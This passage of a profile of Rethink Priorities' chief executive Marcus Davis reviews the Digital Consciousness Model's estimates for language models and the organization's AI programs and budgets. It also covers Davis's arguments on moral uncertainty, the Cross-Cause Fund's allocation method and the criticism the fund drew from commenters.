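The AI research that most resembles Davis's own earlier work concerns whether AI systems are conscious. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) adapted the invertebrate study's approach to machines in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, but they calculated the probabilities from stated assumptions, whereas Davis had relied on his own judgment. Davis is not one of the paper's six authors.

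The model covers 13 "stances" on what consciousness depends on. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among its parts. Others are looser attitudes, such as judging a system by how much like a person it seems. The researchers linked each stance to some of 20 general features, such as intelligence or biological similarity, and those features to 206 more observable indicators. The indicators range from whether a system is made of carbon compounds to how well it solves visual puzzles.

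They then asked experts how likely each system was to have each indicator. If the experts' average was 80%, the indicator was present in about 80% of several hundred simulated runs. In each run, the presence or absence of the indicators changed the estimates for the features, which in turn changed the odds of consciousness. The strongest type of evidence in the model multiplies the odds by 45 if the feature or indicator is present and by 0.1 if it is absent. For one of the weakest, the figures are 1.2 and 0.88.

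All the calculations started from a probability of one in six. The researchers then averaged the results across the 13 stances, giving more weight to those that a separate group of 13 consciousness experts found more plausible.

| System | Source of the indicator data | Median probability of consciousness | Strength of the evidence (likelihood ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | The researchers | 85% | 28.33 |
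| Chickens | 2 experts | 49% | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 16 experts, 10 of whom answered only some questions | 8% | 0.43 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | The researchers | 0.6% | 0.05 |

The likelihood ratio is the more useful number, because it shows how far the evidence should move someone whatever they believed before:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

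A probability of one in six is odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2. Multiplying by 0.43 gives 0.086, which is a probability of about 8%. A person who started at 50% would end up at roughly 30% if the same ratio applied. (The published figures for ELIZA do not quite match. A probability of 0.6% implies a ratio of about 0.03.)

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because they chose the starting point mainly to make differences between the systems easy to see. They are more confident in the comparisons. The evidence counted against the language models, but much less heavily than against ELIZA, and the four systems ranked in the same order from every starting point they tried.

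The average also hides wide disagreement between the stances. The probability for language models rose to 57% on the stance that links consciousness to cognitive complexity and fell to 2% on the one that relies on similarity to living things. Overall, the evidence raised the probability for language models on four stances and lowered it on the other nine, while for chickens it raised the probability on all 13. Someone confident in one of the stances will learn little from the average and should look at the result for that stance instead.

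An outside paper, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), describes the model as the first systematic one of its kind and says its own theory predicts this split between cognitive and biological stances. The split only weakly confirms the model or the theory, because it follows largely from how the researchers defined the stances, with biological similarity counting against any computer program. The result for global workspace theory is more interesting, since that theory doesn't rule out a conscious machine. The evidence still counted against the language models because their internal structure is so unlike a brain's.

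There are reasons to expect the numbers to change. The model treats indicators as largely independent, although many probably reflect the same abilities, so it may count some evidence twice. Some questions are also partly philosophical. Whether a language model has consistent preferences, for instance, depends on what one thinks a preference is, and an expert who already believes in machine consciousness may be quicker to say yes. Researchers can check the answers only by seeing whether the results for familiar cases look sensible. The model gives humans only 85%, partly because it leaves out people's best evidence, their own experience.

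The language models in the study are also old. The paper's examples of 2024 systems are GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in 2025. By late 2026 all three were far behind the best systems, and the researchers had not considered even the 2024 models the most promising candidates for AI consciousness. They are preparing a new version. In August 2026 *The Economist* used the same stances and indicators with newer data and a calibration method from that version.

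### Two new AI programs

The consciousness research led to a permanent program, the AI Cognition Initiative. Hayley Clatterbuck, Derek Shiller and Arvo Muñoz Morán, who all worked on the model, presented it at the initiative's webinar in February 2026. The initiative also studies how AI systems make decisions. According to Rethink Priorities' *Synthetic Cognitive Systems Initiative*, an earlier version of its website, OpenAI paid for three papers on how an AI agent's attitude to risk should relate to that of the person it acts for. An agent investing someone's savings, for example, could take far more risk than that person would. IAPS, by contrast, accepts no money from for-profit organizations.

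Rethink Priorities' *Research Publications* also lists a report in which Shiller estimates the future number of "digital minds", meaning AI systems with enough agency, personality and intelligence to deserve moral consideration. By mid-2026 the initiative was moving into experiments, and Rethink Priorities advertised for a researcher to test how language models take on personas, form preferences and report on their own internal states. The initiative's donation page, *AI Cognition Initiative*, says that researchers and developers already use the consciousness model, but gives no examples. The *Economist* article and the outside paper show that people have noticed the model, but not that any AI company has changed anything because of it.

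The AI Strategy team has much less to show. Kieran Greig, who works on Rethink Priorities' overall strategy, invited people to express interest in analyst jobs in November 2025 and advertised for a team leader in January 2026 (*kierangreig's Quick takes*, 2025). The job ad, *AI Strategy Team Lead*, offered $120,000 to $200,000 a year, with a deadline of February 8. It is unclear whether anyone got the job or whether the team has published anything. Rethink Priorities had asked donors for $270,000 to start the team, or $525,000 to run it at full scale. An extra year of a researcher's time cost $174,000 in 2023. At that rate, the larger sum would pay for about three people for a year.

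### How much it spends

AI is easy to overestimate in Rethink Priorities' work if one goes by the number of projects. These are the figures it published in late 2025:

| Area | Estimated spending, 2025 | Extra funding it could use through 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | $1,595,000 | $2,185,000 |
| Global health and development | $1,035,000 | $1,785,000 |
| Worldview investigations | $825,000 | $2,000,000 |
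| Surveys and data analysis | $355,000 | $305,000 |
| AI strategy | $25,000 | $525,000 |
| Core operations | $1,915,000 | $2,500,000 |

On these figures, Rethink Priorities spent 64 times as much on animal welfare as on AI strategy. The comparison is accurate but misleading on its own, because the AI strategy team did not yet exist and research on AI consciousness falls under worldview investigations, the department that also compares causes. The table also leaves out IAPS and the other sponsored projects. Open Philanthropy's two grants to IAPS in early 2024 totaled $3.7 million, more than twice what Rethink Priorities expected to spend on animals in 2025, though they may have covered more than one year. Most of the AI work within Rethink Priorities as a legal entity was therefore outside its core budget and outside the research program that Davis directs.

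Davis's part in the AI work has been running the organization and raising money for it. He wrote the 2025 funding appeal with Greig and two other colleagues. The appeal listed the AI Strategy team and research on digital minds first among its examples of what more money could pay for. There is no sign that Davis did any of the AI research himself. Wildeford oversaw the governance program as it grew and helped found IAPS, Aird helped lead the original team, and Clatterbuck and her colleagues built the consciousness model. But the two newest AI programs began while Davis was the only chief executive, so he was ultimately responsible for the decision to start them.

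## Sole chief executive: comparing causes under uncertainty

Most of Davis's recent writing is about how to choose between causes. He argues that the choice depends on philosophical questions nobody can answer with much confidence, so donors should not commit entirely to one moral theory or cause. He and Wildeford made an early version of this argument in November 2023, the year before he became the only chief executive. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities opened a fund that puts it into practice.

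### Doubts about expected value

The usual way to choose under uncertainty in EA is to maximize expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and picking the option with the highest total. In *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, Davis and Wildeford (2023) objected that this leads to "fanaticism". A valuable enough outcome makes up for any chance of success, however small, so the method can favor spending everything on schemes that will almost certainly fail. Their examples were interacting with the multiverse and improving the welfare of protons.

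The alternatives have problems too. One is to round very small probabilities down to zero, but then somebody has to choose the cutoff, and a probability just above it can dominate a decision while one just below it is ignored. Other theories build in an aversion to risk, but they break rules that seem just as reasonable. Davis and Wildeford thought a person would need to be perhaps 90% sure of one theory, or of several that agree in practice, before this uncertainty stopped mattering.

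They said Rethink Priorities would keep calculating expected value but would also look for options that do well under several theories. They compared the situation to a casino that won't tell players the rules, and suspected that the best rule of thumb was to spread their bets.

One reader, Marcel D, replied that expected value can handle most of the strange cases if people apply it properly. A far-fetched scheme usually has a tiny chance of doing enormous harm as well as enormous good, and a tiny probability based on a weak argument tends to shrink when examined. This reasoning rules out many bad proposals, but it doesn't help when the good and bad chances fail to cancel, and it is hard to know whether they cancel when the numbers are that small.

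### The 2025 essay

Davis made the full argument in *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* (2025). He begins with easy cases. Nearly everyone agrees that saving 100 lives is better than saving ten or showing 100 people some art for an hour. But a donor choosing between malaria and pandemic prevention has to take a position, knowingly or not, on which ethical theory to use, how to treat risk, and how much to count people who don't exist yet.

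His second premise is that the evidence on such questions is weak, because it consists mostly of thought experiments. He cites a 2013 thesis by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who tested five views about the ethics of creating new people against 12 cases and found that each view had implausible implications in at least one. Beckstead favored the view with the fewest, but Davis points out that people disagree about how much each implausible result should count. He also asks readers to imagine that biologists had ten rival theories of how life began, disagreed about methods, and had little prospect of decisive evidence. He argues that an outsider should then give the leading theory a credence, or degree of belief, of about 10%, and that even a biologist should not go much above 20%.

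The analogy is fair, but it doesn't help much in deciding where to give, because a donor needs to find the right action, not the right theory. If eight of the ten theories favored the same charity, the donor could be confident in choosing it while still unsure about every theory.

The third premise deals with this. Davis used Rethink Priorities' "moral parliament", a tool that divides a budget among projects according to how much credence the user gives different moral theories. He entered three projects each from global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. With the same beliefs and facts, changing the method for combining the theories could give any of the three areas at least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it. Adding a single pest control project changed the results considerably under one voting method.

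The choice of method therefore matters a great deal, and Davis's last premise is that nobody has strong grounds for choosing one. Philosophers have worked on the problem only since about 2000. The best-known proposal, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, averages the theories' scores, weighted by the credence in each theory. Davis thinks the best philosophical argument for it is weaker evidence than a single randomized trial, and people in EA already distrust single trials.

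Averaging also has a technical flaw. Suppose a donor has 10% credence in one theory and 0.1% in an otherwise identical theory in which everything is 100,000 times more important. The donor thinks the second theory is 100 times less likely, but it counts 1,000 times as much in the average (0.001 × 100,000 = 100, against 0.1 × 1 = 0.1).

Davis makes a good case for his conclusion that nobody should be confident that any one cause, whether preventing catastrophes, helping animals or helping the global poor, is the best use of money. He also takes the argument as a reason to diversify, but says that a full defense of this is beyond the essay's scope, which leaves the essay's largest gap. A donor who is very unsure which of three charities is best can still give everything to the one with the highest expected value. Dividing the money requires some further rule, and by Davis's own account no such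 rule has much support.

### Objections to the essay

Davis is using a philosophical argument against philosophical arguments, but he says his target is high confidence, not philosophy as such. He also denies that his argument implies "anything goes". A charity that does the same job as another at a higher cost is worse on practically every theory, so donors can still tell a scam from a good malaria charity.

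The longest challenge in the comments came from a reader named Lukas, who rejects moral realism, the view that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone thinks. He argued that if there are no such answers, a person can reasonably form firm convictions on a disputed question, such as whether creating happy people is good, even when others disagree. Davis replied that even then, people would still have to bargain over their differences. He added that he and Lukas were now trading analogies without decisive evidence on either side, which was the situation he had described. Lukas's argument is reasonable for people spending their own money, but weaker for foundations and pooled funds, Davis's main audience, because they spend on behalf of people with different convictions.

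Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, puts 100% credence in one form of utilitarianism, yet he is more uncertain than Davis about some of these choices. By his estimate, GiveWell's top charities affect the welfare of tiny soil animals 87,600 times as much as that of humans, because saving lives changes how much land people farm. He cannot tell whether the effect on these animals is good or bad. Few people will accept the figure, but Grilo's position shows that someone can be certain of a moral theory and still not know which cause to choose.

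The essay also prompted a poll of EA newsletter readers. *July ’25 EA Newsletter Poll* (2025) said that there is "no neutral position" between causes and that the choice of cause probably affects a donor's impact more than anything else. If one of three causes is far better than the others, an equal split achieves only about a third of what was possible. That is a large loss if the donor could have known which cause was best.

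### Three kinds of uncertainty

In Clearer Thinking's *What beats intuition when it comes to doing good?* (2026), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Davis divided the problem into three parts: empirical uncertainty about what will happen if a donor funds something, normative uncertainty about what matters and how much, and meta-normative uncertainty about how to decide when moral views conflict.

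An invented example shows why the third kind matters. A donor has $1 million to give and is torn between three moral theories, which score two groups of charities as follows:

| | Credence | Animal charities | Health charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 50% | 10 | 2 |
| Second theory | 25% | 1 | 4 |
| Third theory | 25% | 1 | 4 |
| Average, weighted by credence | | 5.5 | 3 |

If the donor averages the scores, animals get 5.5 and health gets 3, so the whole $1 million goes to animals. If the donor instead splits the budget by credence, $500,000 goes to animals, which the first theory favors, and $250,000 for each of the other two theories goes to health, which they both favor, so each cause gets $500,000.

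Averaging takes account of how strongly each theory favors an option, but it needs all the scores to be in the same unit, and there is no agreed way to convert them. Dividing the first theory's scores by three would not change how it compares the options, yet health would then win by 2.33 to 2.17 and get all the money. Splitting avoids this problem but ignores strength, so health would still get half the money if the second and third theories favored it only slightly. The split also does worse by the averaging donor's standards, earning 4.25 points per dollar instead of 5.5.

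Davis told Greenberg that he was "pretty sympathetic" to splitting, partly because of the uncertainty. He preferred it for both practical and theoretical reasons, though he was not certain it was right. He said an ordinary donor with $1,000 to give should mostly ignore the third kind of uncertainty, and that the easiest answer is to give the money to GiveWell. He thinks foundations giving away millions should take that uncertainty seriously.

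### Models against intuition

Greenberg was more skeptical of putting such decisions into spreadsheets. People trust a number because it came out of a calculation, he said, even when an estimate of 1,000 really means "plus or minus 950". Models can also be brittle. When he disagrees with an assumption in someone else's spreadsheet, he tends to throw out the whole model.

Davis agreed that both problems are common. His remedy for false precision was to enter a range for each uncertain quantity and simulate many outcomes, as he and Wildeford had done in their vaccine study. On brittleness, he answered that visible assumptions can be changed. A skeptic can copy the spreadsheet, enter a different number and see whether the conclusion changes, which is impossible with a hunch.

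Greenberg also suggested concentrating on the two or three factors that matter most. Davis replied that it is hard to know which those are before building the model, and doubted that GiveWell's researchers could have picked them out in advance from the dozens of inputs in their spreadsheets. They agreed that a modeler should start simple, and that a conflict between a model and one's intuition is worth investigating. But Davis trusts intuition mainly where people have had a lot of practice. He can usually tell from a short description whether he will like a film, for example, but he doesn't think anyone has a comparable feel for how to combine moral theories.

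Davis mainly defended models by asking why a gut feeling would do better on a problem that a sophisticated model can't capture. This is a good reply to people who reject models outright, but it doesn't show that the models are reliable. Although GiveWell can check some of its inputs against trials, nobody can check whether resources were split correctly between chicken welfare and pandemic prevention. When Greenberg described a planned experiment on decision-making methods, Davis said one might find out who was right about a personal decision, but acknowledged that this could be impossible in morality.

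### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities estimated that only 2% of the EA movement's prioritization work in 2025 compared specific options across causes. The Cross-Cause Fund makes such comparisons to divide pooled donations among eight existing funds: two in global health, three in animal welfare, and one each for nuclear weapons, AI and biological threats.

Rethink Priorities explained the method when it launched the fund. For each of the eight funds being compared, staff estimate how much good an extra dollar does and how quickly that falls as the fund receives more. They break the estimates down by six time periods, the last starting 500 years from now, and by eight attitudes to risk. They then score the funds under 14 "worldviews". Each worldview has its own exchange rates between outcomes, such as a year of human life and a year of a chicken's suffering, and its own attitude to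 risk and to the future. Under five of the 14, which hold 30% of the total credence, anything more than 100 years away counts for nothing.

Nine methods of combining the worldviews then produce nine different splits of the budget. The final recommendation is a weighted average of these splits, which amounts to giving each method a share of the budget in proportion to its credence. Davis leans toward this rule, and he has said that he chose the aggregation methods.

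He also set the model's discount for AI, which cuts the estimated cost-effectiveness of everything except AI work by 40% because AI might cause a catastrophe or make today's projects pointless. When a reader asked where the figure came from, Davis said he had informally asked several people who work on AI or cause prioritization, including some at AI companies, and added his own judgment. He said it did not come from a rigorous model, and he hopes to replace it with a formal survey or expert panel.

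The exact size of the discount apparently matters less than one would expect. Davis said that raising it to 90% moves little money to AI and reduces the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applies to nuclear and biological work. This change cuts the value of everything except AI work from 60% of the original estimate to 10%. He attributed the result to interactions between attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and the ways of combining worldviews. For instance, a worldview that avoids long shots will not favor AI work just because the alternatives have become less effective.

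At launch, about 46% of the money was to go to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Readers quoted these figures in the comments, and Davis did not dispute them. The other 54% was for global health and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* warns that the split among the catastrophic-risk funds is less certain than the rest of the allocation, because it depends on guesses about how likely each threat is to end humanity.

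The first round distributed more than $700,000, according to Rethink Priorities, while the recommended split assumes a budget of $200 million. Diminishing returns are a good reason to spread that much money around. They hardly apply to $700,000, so splitting it depends more on the moral argument for hedging, unless donors see themselves as contributing to a much larger pool.

After the first round, Grilo asked where the model's estimate of 3.6 to 22 hens helped per dollar for campaigns against cages came from. Laura Duffy, who worked on the estimate, said she had combined an outside evaluator's figure with one from the charity running the campaigns, which she had adjusted using rough guesses. In checking, she found a typing error in the upper end, which should have been 29. She also agreed that the estimate reflected average past results, when the model should use the effect of the next dollar.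 Grilo could find these weaknesses because the numbers were public, as Davis had argued to Greenberg, though several of the numbers were still guesses.

Grilo also objected that the model leaves out side effects such as those on soil animals. Davis replied that he did not want deeply uncertain side effects to dominate every result. Yet the model includes effects more than 500 years away, which are hardly more certain. Duffy defended the difference by saying that researchers already have ways to model the long-term future and broadly agree that human extinction would be bad, while nobody knows whether a given change helps or harms soil animals. Treating the two differently is reasonable, but it is a judgment call that greatly affects the results.

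### The charge of bias

Nick Laing, another commenter, praised the work but argued that a model with so many judgment calls needed a more balanced team. He had asked Claude, an AI model, to rank the researchers' interests based on their published work. By his account, half the team had been strong advocates for animals, and none had a special interest in global health.

Davis replied that no EA organization is unbiased on this question, including his own, which was why it published its assumptions. He said Laing's list did not show the main contributors. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started her EA career in global health, and Rethink Priorities' global health researchers had commented on the assumptions. People from all three cause areas had complained to him that the organization was too friendly to one or both of the others. He asked critics to point to particular inputs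 they thought were wrong.

Laing answered that he had taken the names from a team page linked on the fund's website. He had some reason to, since Rethink Priorities says on that site that the project team comes mostly from two departments, and the team page belongs to one of them. Laing also said the organization tended to answer criticism with polished rebuttals and rarely changed its mind. Davis apologized for coming across as defensive and cited his answer about the AI discount as one where he had admitted a weakness.

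Laing's method was crude, and Davis is right that a specific error would be better evidence of bias than a list of past jobs. But few donors have time to audit 14 worldviews, and checking the inputs may not reveal what the team left out. It is more useful to examine Davis's own role. He chose the aggregation methods, which by his own argument may matter more than the moral theories, and he set the AI discount. He also used to help manage the EA Animal Welfare Fund, one of the recipients, as Laing pointed out and Davis confirmed.

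Rethink Priorities also has a financial conflict of interest. Six of the eight funds belong to organizations that have given it grants: the EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Navigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Rethink Priorities discloses these grants and says it chose the funds independently. None of this shows that the split is wrong, but an outside review of the model would be more useful than further assurances about the staff.

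### The missing impact evaluation

In the 2025 funding appeal, Davis and his colleagues wrote that they were developing a system to track what their research leads other organizations to do, and that they planned to present results in 2026. They do not appear to have published any by early December. In August Rethink Priorities held a webinar on a different subject, measuring the impact of organizations that raise money for charities.

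Davis told Greenberg in March that the organization's work had directly improved "tens of millions of dollars in grants", and possibly hundreds of millions. That is far more than the 2019 survey could show. The claim may well be true, since the organization now advises large foundations, but Davis did not name the grants or explain how he reached the total, and an impact evaluation would have to include both.
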